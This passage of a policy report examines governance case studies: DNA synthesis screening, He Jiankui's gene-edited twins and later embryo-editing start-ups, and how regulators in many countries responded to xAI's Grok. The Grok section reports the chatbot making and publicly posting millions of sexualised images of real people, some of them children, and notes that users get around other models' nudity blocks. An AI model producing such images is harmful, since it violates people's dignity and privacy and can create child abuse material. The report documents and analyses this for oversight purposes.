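Some companies responded to the 2024 framework before anyone enforced it. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* cites the funding condition and promises to comply, and Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* makes a similar declaration. But Eurofins Genomics now owns Blue Heron, which had been checking orders for two decades. Its statement shows that the condition can get a company that already screens carefully to declare its practice, which is easier than getting a careless company to change.

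The 15% threshold also shows the limits of the pressure to screen. A supplier whose customers are private companies loses nothing by staying out, so it has little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Even a supplier that serves both private and federally funded customers may screen only the orders that the policy covers. NTI notes that the policy encourages screening for everyone but doesn't require it.

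Kevin Esvelt hopes that suppliers will nevertheless apply the checks to all their customers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. One system for every order may well be simpler to run than two. In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. A later president could also change the policy without asking Congress, much as Trump discarded the 2024 framework.

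CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Buyers need this list, but IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that screening by about 80% of suppliers could meaningfully reduce the risk only if malicious customers can't tell who screens. The list makes this easier to guess, though a supplier missing from it may still screen its orders.

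Reporting matters too, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another, as buyers of nuclear equipment could before exporters shared their refusals. A report after the first refusal could prevent further attempts. Companies have found it hard to report their own customers because they want to protect those customers' trust and trade secrets. The new policy requires screening systems to send flagged orders directly to federal authorities, which gives companies less say over what is reported.

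Foreign suppliers would have to comply with American screening requirements to sell DNA in the United States. For this reason, Mehta and Hopkins argue that such requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, although they put the US share of synthetic DNA purchases at only 30% to 40%. The higher figure assumes that suppliers that screen orders from American customers also screen orders from others. Large Chinese firms, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the IGSC and say that they screen, although China has no national policy requiring it.

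Purchasing conditions have much less effect when both the seller and the buyer are outside the countries that impose them. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by their suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to cost and a lack of rules, not to opposition. If they are right, free software and help with customer checks may get more of these suppliers to screen than the threat of losing American customers would, since many of them sell little in the United States.

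## Gene-edited babies: a scientist breaks a professional norm

Unlike DNA manufacturers, who can refuse suspicious orders, the scientists who agreed that nobody should yet make a genetically altered baby had no way to block someone who tried. The editing tool was cheap, and many fertility laboratories already had the skill to inject it into an egg. The scientists relied mostly on researchers wanting to keep the respect of their peers. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biologist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited.

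### Editing that children inherit

He Jiankui used CRISPR, a method researchers developed in 2012 for cutting DNA at a chosen point. The cell repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair to switch off a gene or rewrite part of it. Doctors already use CRISPR on somatic cells, such as blood or liver cells. These cells play no part in reproduction, so an error affects only the patient. Heritable genome editing alters an egg, sperm or embryo used to create a child, who can pass the change on to later generations.

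CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, or the cell repairs the cut badly and loses DNA. It may also change only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing before implanting it. If a tenth of the cells carried a harmful edit, scattered at random, a test of five cells would miss it about 59% of the time.

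### Rules with conditions attached

Scientific and ethics bodies had issued many statements on heritable gene editing before 2018. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) examined 61 statements from about three years, some of which rejected the practice outright. *Call for Germline Editing Moratorium* (Akst) reports that in 2015 the chairman of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents makers of gene and cell therapies, and four other researchers argued that nobody should edit human eggs, sperm or embryos. A 1997 European convention forbids genetic changes meant to be passed on to a person's descendants, but China never joined it.

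Other influential statements set conditions for using the technique in the clinic. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 said that it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In February 2017 the US National Academies went further, saying that regulators might permit trials to prevent a serious disease, under strict oversight and where no reasonable alternative existed. He Jiankui cited the Academies' report to support his project, although the project clearly did not meet the report's conditions.

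After his announcement, the organisers of the second summit said that the risks were still too great for trials. Even then, they said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them, as quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Such conditions make a norm easier to accept for people who would reject a permanent ban, but they also let an ambitious researcher decide for himself that he has met them.

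### The experiment and those who knew

According to *Designing babies* (2025), the couples had answered an advertisement. In each couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not. The team created embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people inherit a variant of this gene that protects them against HIV.

The twins gained little from the editing. CRISPR had made changes that differed from the natural variant, and nobody had tested their effects. One girl also kept a working copy of the gene. Clinics could already stop a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. Chinese investigators later found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval. He had also sent other people to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred men with HIV from IVF.

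Several American scientists had known something of He Jiankui's plan. Michael Deem of Rice University, his former doctoral supervisor, worked with him on the project. Stephen Quake of Stanford heard about it early and urged him to get ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of a pregnancy in April 2018, at least seven months before the public did. Mello objected and asked not to hear any more. None of the three alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. No international body existed to receive such a report, and scientists normally keep a colleague's unpublished work confidential.

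*MIT Technology Review* broke the story on 25 November 2018, two days before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, after its reporter found documents in a registry of clinical trials. By the next day more than a hundred Chinese scientists had condemned the work, the university had denied knowing about it, and China's National Health Commission had ordered an investigation. The science ministry suspended his research on 29 November. The university dismissed him in January 2019, when provincial investigators reported their findings. No journal published his paper on the twins, and *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an article in which he had proposed ethical principles for such work.

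On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* puts the fine at about $430,000 and reports that the court also revealed the birth of a third edited baby. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court heard the case in private, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed the evidence or whether officials had known more than they admitted.

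The prosecutors had to rely on a general offence because China's 2003 rules against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Since January 2021, the civil code has also required research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. The legislature took a little over two years, much less than the American government has needed to regulate DNA orders, but it acted only after three children had been born.

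### The pause that governments never declared

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists, including some of CRISPR's inventors, proposed a moratorium in *Nature* on the clinical use of heritable genome editing. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reported that governments would publicly declare that they would not allow such use for around five years. After that, any government could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, and established that its society broadly agreed. The proposal needed no treaty, and governments could have joined one at a time.

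Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, strongly backed the proposed moratorium, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes a divided profession. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR, did not sign the call for it. She preferred strict regulation to a moratorium that might last indefinitely and offered no route to responsible use. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO), doubted that a vague moratorium was the answer. Countries' differing values and health needs were a further obstacle, and *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) calls them a central problem for international rules.

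In July 2021, the WHO committee recommended a public registry of genome-editing trials, a confidential way to report illegal or unethical work, and cooperation to stop researchers and patients from seeking out countries with weak oversight. It did not call for a moratorium. A reporting channel would have given the Americans who knew about He Jiankui's plans a place to report them. The WHO can't make its member states adopt these recommendations.

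Many countries already had rules. Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and two colleagues looked for laws, regulations, guidelines and treaties covering 106 countries for a 2020 survey in *The CRISPR Journal*, and found relevant documents for 96. Seventy of those countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five more prohibited it with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. Journalists still cite the figure of 70 (Fortune, 2025).

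The survey left out more than 80 countries, and its total combines criminal statutes with professional guidelines. It also did not measure enforcement. Under its 2003 rules, China would have counted as a prohibiting country when the twins were born.

### Companies choose a jurisdiction

Since 2025, several American start-ups have openly taken up embryo editing. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced the first, Manhattan Project, in August 2025 and told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Tie's next venture, Origin Genomics, has promised to operate only in the United States. By September it was testing its technology on cells in New York, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

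Preventive, a San Francisco company, has more money. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, puts its funding at $30 million and lists Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman, among its backers. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington argues that correcting a few cells in an embryo is far easier than treating an adult whose disease has already done damage. Preventive says it will not begin human trials until it has established safety (Business Standard, 2025). That promise is useful, but the company itself will decide when safety has been established.

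None of these companies can lawfully run such a trial in the United States. For about a decade, a clause in Congress's yearly spending bills has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves an edited embryo. The clause has worked as a national ban, but it lapses if Congress fails to renew it in any year. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to have it revised.

Companies can also get around the clause by going abroad. Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter told KQED that embryo editing is legal there, but Baylis and her colleagues had listed the Emirates among the five countries that prohibit edited pregnancies with exceptions. The reporter may have been describing research, or the law may have changed. Demand there dates back at least to He Jiankui's announcement, since a fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to him within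 weeks to ask for training. The co-founder of a third company, Bootstrap Bio, has talked about gene-editing trials in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry said that with good funding a team could "probably get this done" in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months.

Three-person IVF, a related technique, suggests that such leakage is likely. It combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a donor to avoid certain inherited diseases. The same clause in the spending bills keeps it out of American clinics, but in 2016 a New York doctor reported a birth after doing part of the procedure in Mexico. Clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely, according to a STAT investigation described in the Center for Genetics and Society's *At meeting on guardrails for gene editing of human embryos*.

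Owners of the technology can also restrict its use through licences. The Broad Institute, which licenses two newer and more precise kinds of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline. This could deter a company that needs respectable investors. But a patent applies only in countries that have granted it, and a clinic willing to infringe one could use the technology without the institute's help.

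Three professional bodies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium in May 2025: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. ISCT (2025) gives three reasons: there is no good evidence of safety, few patients would need the technique, and there is no ethical agreement on it. The three bodies repeated the call in November, after the news about the start-ups. The statement has no legal force, as BioNews points out. The signatories also give up little by following it, because their members mostly work on somatic treatments. Those members would gain nothing from embryo editing and could lose public trust if it went wrong.

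### Deterred, or not yet able

Nobody has publicly reported another edited baby since He Jiankui's three. His punishment and disgrace may have deterred imitators. Or embryo editing may not have worked well enough to be worth attempting, in which case the norm has not been seriously tested.

He Jiankui's case is a good argument for deterrence. He used a cruder method than those available now and had no reliable evidence that it was safe, but still produced three children. Poor technique evidently does not stop a reckless person, so something else must have discouraged reckless people since. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. He sought official approval, the Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and he has reported no pregnancy. His government restrained him more than his peers did, but after 2018 governments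 were watching for such attempts.

However, eight years without another known attempt are weaker evidence of deterrence than they seem. Between the arrival of CRISPR in 2012 and the end of 2018, one scientist is known to have tried to create gene-edited babies. If attempts continued at that average rate of one every six years, there would still be about a 26% chance of seeing none in the next eight. More people are now able to try, which makes the lack of known attempts slightly stronger evidence, but a clinic could also have kept a birth secret.

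The timing of the start-ups fits the second explanation better, because they appeared as the technique improved while the penalties stayed the same. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University found that CRISPR had deleted or rearranged large stretches of DNA in human embryos (Genetic Literacy Project, *Will gene editing human embryos ever be safe?*, 2021). In June 2026 the same laboratory reported finding no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities after base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. But most of the embryos were still mosaics, and those that received the editor as RNA instead of protein stopped developing. Egli's team called clinical use premature. Better technique may not be the only reason the companies appeared, since some observers also expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules.

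Professional disapproval also seems to be weakening. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that Egli's team may have broken it. Egli disagrees that his work leads towards enhancement, and his embryos were never meant for pregnancy. Zimmer (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic tests of embryos, will pay for his next experiments. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, complained that the Hastings Center, a leading bioethics institute, had lent Tie credibility by inviting her to a public debate in April 2026.

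Fear of punishment has not prevented dishonesty in Chinese gene-editing research either. In November 2026 the authorities dismissed two researchers and disciplined several others after a child died in a trial that did not involve embryos. Investigators found that the scientists had not flagged warning signs from animal tests and had left the death out of their paper, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026).

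The two explanations make different predictions about what will happen once a laboratory can edit embryos without mosaicism. If clinics in permissive countries then have a dependable method and paying customers, but still refuse because they fear for their licences or reputations, the norm is restraining them. If the first pregnancies follow within a year or two, technical problems were probably the main obstacle. Researchers could look for evidence sooner by asking embryologists in confidence why they have not tried, and asking clinics how often patients or companies have approached them.

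For now, both explanations seem likely to be right about different people. Academics depend on grants, journals and a university post, and He Jiankui lost all of these within months. Companies depend instead on investors and customers, who may care more about whether the product works and where it is legal.

### The case against a ban

Some people think the prohibition itself does harm. In 2015 the philosopher Julian Savulescu and colleagues argued that researchers have a moral duty to continue editing embryos in the laboratory, because anyone who holds back work that could save lives shares responsibility for the deaths it would have prevented. Savulescu nonetheless called He Jiankui's experiment on healthy embryos "monstrous".

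The argument is most persuasive for couples who would pass a disease to every embryo they conceive. Other couples at risk can usually avoid this by using IVF and implanting an embryo that tests healthy. Such couples, with no healthy embryo to choose, are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit. The numbers are larger elsewhere, with perhaps 200 couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

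Defenders of a moratorium reply that no sick child is waiting for this treatment. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, pointed out in 2018 that an embryo before implantation is a possible person, and that the parents can still adopt, use a donor or decide against having a child. These points make a moratorium less like withholding a medicine, but they do not fully address the case of couples who will have a genetically related child anyway, since that child would then live with the disease.

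Other supporters want enhancement, such as taller or cleverer children. Berry told the Berkeley audience that this was the point of gene editing and that editing had hardly any medical benefit. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped to organise the meeting, thinks artificial intelligence is likely to destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation might prevent it. Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because it depends on upbringing and on many genes that each have a small effect. A professional society's disapproval will probably not sway supporters who sincerely hold such views.

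A fixed-term pause answers part of the ethical objection, because it allows laboratory research to continue and requires a new decision when it ends. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) calls for no clinical use for at least ten years, and for longer if strong ethical and legal rules are not yet in place. There is no deadline for creating those rules, so the pause could become permanent without a legislature voting for a ban.

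## Grok's sexualised images: regulators act separately against one developer

A start-up that wants to edit embryos needs only one country that will allow it, but authorities in dozens of countries may each have some power over a company that offers a chatbot worldwide. In January 2026 many of these authorities acted against xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, within weeks of one another and without a common plan.

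xAI makes Grok, a chatbot built into Musk's social media platform, X. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. Some of the people shown were children.

### How many images

Two organisations used samples of Grok's public posts to estimate how many sexualised images it had made. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million images of women over nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated about three million images of women, men and children over eleven days from 29 December.

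The CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that period. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to all 4.6 million images.

The sample is large enough to estimate the total precisely, but the figure for children is much rougher. The CCDH estimated about 23,000 sexualised images of children, or 0.5% of the total, from about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000. The 23,000 figure is a central estimate, and no court has examined the images behind it, but the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle treats it as a minimum count of child abuse images in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

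The CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so neither total is a count of illegal images. X sued the CCDH in 2023 over earlier research, and a judge dismissed the case the next year. But the newspaper's separate estimate also runs into the millions.

### Which rules applied

Criminal law in most countries forbids sexual images of children, and many countries also forbid sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. Blocking requests to show a person naked was also an industry custom. OpenAI and Google do this, although users can get around the blocks, according to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for AI models, instead advertised a "spicy" mode. Vergnolle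 cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X said it would treat anyone who used Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. This puts the blame on users, but British and European law also gives large platforms duties. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), they must identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

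Regulators have so far established few breaches. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that Grok's image tools had violated Canadian privacy law. By early December, neither the British nor the European investigation had reached even a provisional finding against X over the images.

### Who acted, and when

The table counts days from 1 January 2026 because the story was first widely reported in the first days of that month. Users had made similar images by May 2025, so counting from the earliest known cases would add more than seven months.

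| Authority | First action | Legal power | Change tied to it | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French ministers and prosecutors | Ministers reported Grok to prosecutors, 2 January (1 day) | Criminal law | None | Police searched X's Paris offices in February. Musk missed a hearing in April |
| Ofcom, the UK online safety regulator | Contacted X, 5 January (4 days) | Online Safety Act 2023 | X fixed a gap in its age checks for pornography | Open, and narrowed to illegal content in October |
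| European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents, 8 January (7 days) | DSA | None | Formal case since 26 January, undecided in December |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, 10 January (9 days) | Ministry's power to block online services | Safety commitments | Access restored 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, 11 January (10 days) | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Extra safety measures | Access restored 23 January |
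| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, 14 January (13 days) | State law | None | Ordered xAI to stop, 16 January. Attorneys general elsewhere wrote to xAI a week later |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok, 16 January (15 days) | Laws on child pornography and cybercrime | Promise to remove certain tools | Access restored 21 January |
| UK Information Commissioner | Opened an investigation, 3 February (33 days) | Data protection law | None | Investigation |
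| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an investigation, 17 February (47 days) | EU data protection law | None | Investigation |

The most important changes applied to all users, so they are hard to credit to any one authority. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* reports that on 9 January X let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account, but that people could still use other routes, including Grok's own website. On 14 January the company announced that Grok on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

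The first of these steps came on 9 January, a day before any country blocked Grok. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) gives the same date as Ofcom's deadline for X to explain itself. The second, stricter step came after two national blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation. This order suggests that regulators influenced the company, though bad publicity was growing over the same days and may have had as much effect.

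The changes were also incomplete. A week later, the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A Commission official told reporters on 26 January that the Commission was not convinced by X's measures (BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*). In June, people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

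### Standing powers and new laws

Ofcom could open a formal case within eleven days because by January it already had the power to demand records from X and fine it. Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025.

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom could investigate images that Grok posted on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. On 3 February it concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Act does not cover a chatbot if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*.

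A new law can close such gaps but takes longer. Members of the European Parliament proposed a ban on "nudification" systems, which make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The EU adopted the ban in July 2026 as part of wider changes to its AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That was 335 days after the start of the count, which is fast for European legislation, partly because a package of amendments was already under negotiation.

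The ban covers general chatbots as well as specialised apps, unless they have adequate technical safeguards. It also covers systems that make child abuse images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the DSA vigorously. The new ban adds to the DSA, whose strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, by covering anyone who supplies a prohibited system in the EU. But it doesn't help to finish the case against X, which depends on the DSA.

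In January, the British government also said it would bring into force a 2025 offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had already passed. It separately planned to ban nudification tools. Burton notes doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* about whether that ban would cover a general system such as Grok.

### Interim orders and final decisions

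An interim order tells a company to do or stop something while an authority investigates whether it broke the law. Authorities issue these orders when waiting for a final decision could allow serious harm. An interim order requires less proof than a final decision, but it should be temporary because the company may turn out to be innocent.

Final decisions are slow partly because the company has a right to answer. In a DSA case, the Commission first issues preliminary findings. The company can then inspect the file and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its view before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

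The Commission opened an earlier DSA investigation of X in December 2023 and fined X €120 million over transparency two years later. The part about X's recommender systems, which choose the posts that users see, was still open in January 2026, when the Commission extended it, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 but announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Grok case took as long as the transparency decision, the Commission would decide it in January 2028. At the pace of the Meta case, it would not reach preliminary findings until summer 2028.

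The Commission can impose interim measures on X if the company makes no meaningful changes, according to IT-Online, but has kept to the ordinary procedure. Ofcom must ask a court for such an order. The court can require payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained to a House of Lords committee in *Online Safety Act* (2026) why this route is slow. To get an interim order, Ofcom must show that the company is probably breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to wait for the investigation to finish. In practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggested that reasonable grounds to suspect a breach should be enough if the case is urgent and threatens serious harm to the public interest.

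Fines have been of little use so far against smaller services. Griffiths reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers, and that two of them had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the providers are overseas, and some have arranged their companies to avoid enforcement. A company as large as X is more likely to have British assets that a court could seize.

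### Italy blocks first and investigates afterwards

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used interim orders against AI companies more boldly. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal details. The Garante said OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

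The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The interim order produced these changes in 29 days. The Garante's final penalty, a €15 million fine, came in December 2024. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, almost three years after OpenAI had made its changes.

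Italy's order against ChatGPT prompted Spain and France to open inquiries, but no other European authority blocked ChatGPT. In April 2023 the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force, which published a preliminary report in May 2024.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It asked for information on 28 January 2025. The companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and on 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could often keep using it. Authorities in several other countries, including Ireland and France, then asked DeepSeek how it handled data. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because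 the two companies control the main route to phone users.

Interim orders therefore worked better against OpenAI, which wanted to stay in the Italian market and had the staff to make changes, than against a company that denied operating there.

It was harder for Italy to act against Grok than it had been to act against ChatGPT. OpenAI had no European base in March 2023, so any EU country's data protection authority could act against it. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, which makes the Irish authority its lead regulator on data protection. The DSA also concentrates power, because national regulators lose their authority over suspected breaches once the Commission opens a formal case on them. This spares companies 27 overlapping investigations, but it also means that one slow authority can delay the others.

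### Whether separate actions added up

Acting separately helped the regulators because no government could veto another's action. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had all blocked Grok by day 15, and a joint negotiation would probably not have agreed on an agenda by then.

The three governments also settled with the company separately. The blocks lasted 22 days in Indonesia, 12 in Malaysia and 5 in the Philippines, and ended after the company promised changes or added safeguards. The governments could have agreed on one test, such as an independent check that Grok refused these requests both in its app and on X, and kept the blocks in place until Grok passed. Restoring access on a promise was quicker but gave up much of their leverage, though they kept some because they could block Grok again.

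The threat of what larger markets might do probably mattered more than the size of these ones. If a country provides 10% of a company's revenue, blocking the company there costs it about 0.2% of its annual revenue each week, so a block would have to last about 31 weeks to cost as much as a fine of 6% of annual revenue. But a block starts immediately and ends when the company complies, whereas a fine may come two years later or be overturned. In Brazil, a Supreme Court judge blocked all of X on 30 August 2024 after Musk refused to name a legal representative, and lifted the block 39 days later, once X had complied with the court's orders.

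Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said on 9 January 2026 that all options were on the table, including a ban on X. *X under formal UK probe over Grok's sexualized images* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom was more cautious about blocking when it opened its case three days later. Canada's AI minister ruled out a ban. If xAI was following these responses, it had reason to doubt that any of the larger democracies would ban X.

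Retaliation by the United States made such threats riskier. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner and the head of the CCDH, accusing them of censoring Americans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) noted that the Commission opened its Grok case knowing that it risked more criticism from the White House. Vergnolle describes the later American pressure on European regulators as intense.

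It is hard to tell whether this slowed anyone down. The Commission still brought findings against Meta in December, in a slow case that began before Donald Trump returned to office. American authorities were also divided. California took action against xAI under its own law, which makes it harder to dismiss the affair as European censorship.

Other tools also remained available despite the pressure on Grok. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. When his team tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person, none refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. At least two sites appeared to rely on Qwen, a publicly downloadable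 model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

These visits do not prove that users moved there from Grok, because such sites existed long before January and there is no comparable count from before the restrictions. One analysis found that in early January Grok was making about 84 times as many sexualised images an hour as the five leading deepfake sites combined, so restricting it probably reduced the total even if many users moved to those sites. The restrictions also removed the tool from a public feed where millions of people could see the results and copy the idea.

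Small sites still do serious harm to the people on them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time; the other links included pages that paired a politician's portrait with a nudification app. The researchers want app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to be required to prevent this. A regulator can act through those businesses even when a site's owner ignores it. The Commission has started to do so by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

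### The danger of fast blocking powers

Blocking a platform also silences people who have done nothing wrong. When Brazil blocked X, users lost access to lawful news and debate as well as the accounts the court objected to, and the judge threatened to fine anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the block. Indonesia, the first country to block Grok, has long filtered the internet, including material it considers anti-Islamic. Governments can use the same power to block a critic within days, even if they first used it for a good reason.

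Musk made this complaint about Britain, saying that Starmer's government wanted "any excuse for censorship". Mann quotes Ofcom's reply that it is not a censor and does not tell platforms to take down particular posts. That fairly describes its ordinary work, but a court order blocking X would remove every post at once. Even a commentator in TechRound who called the threat of blocking a "game-changer" wanted regulators to use it sparingly and with legal checks.

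One safeguard is a narrow trigger, and sexual images of children are a good candidate because whether they are illegal depends little on anybody's political opinions. Griffiths's phrase, "serious harm to the public interest", is much wider and could cover a riot or an election rumour. He also proposed letting Ofcom seek orders against sites that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again, and allowing an existing order to be extended to copies of a site without returning to court. Both proposals would help against operators who keep moving their sites, but each would weaken a check on mistakes.

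Expiry dates on emergency orders limit the damage from a wrong decision. EU data protection law lets a national authority bypass the lead regulator in an emergency, but for no more than three months. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. An online safety regulator could have a similar power to act first, provided its order ended after two weeks unless a judge confirmed it.

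Griffiths suggested something similar, an emergency power for Ofcom to give a company instructions directly, with "appropriate limits and safeguards" that he left Parliament to design. The court would then review the order after it took effect instead of before. That review must also be quick. In the ChatGPT case, three years passed between Italy's order and the judgment that annulled the fine, and a small company kept out of a market for even part of that time might go out of business before the court ruled in its favour.

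Regulators can also limit an order to one function. The Asian governments blocked Grok but not the rest of X, and the new European ban applies only to the part of a system that makes the prohibited images. But an internet provider cannot switch off a single feature inside another company's app, so if that company refuses to do it, the regulator must either block the whole service or leave the feature running.

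## Chip export controls and Pax Silica: states restrict what outsiders can build

The authorities that acted against Grok could do so only once people in their countries were using it. Since 2022 the United States and a few allies have tried to act much earlier, by controlling the chips needed to train powerful AI models. Their main target is China, the only other country with well-funded companies close to the front of the field.

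### Why chips are a chokepoint

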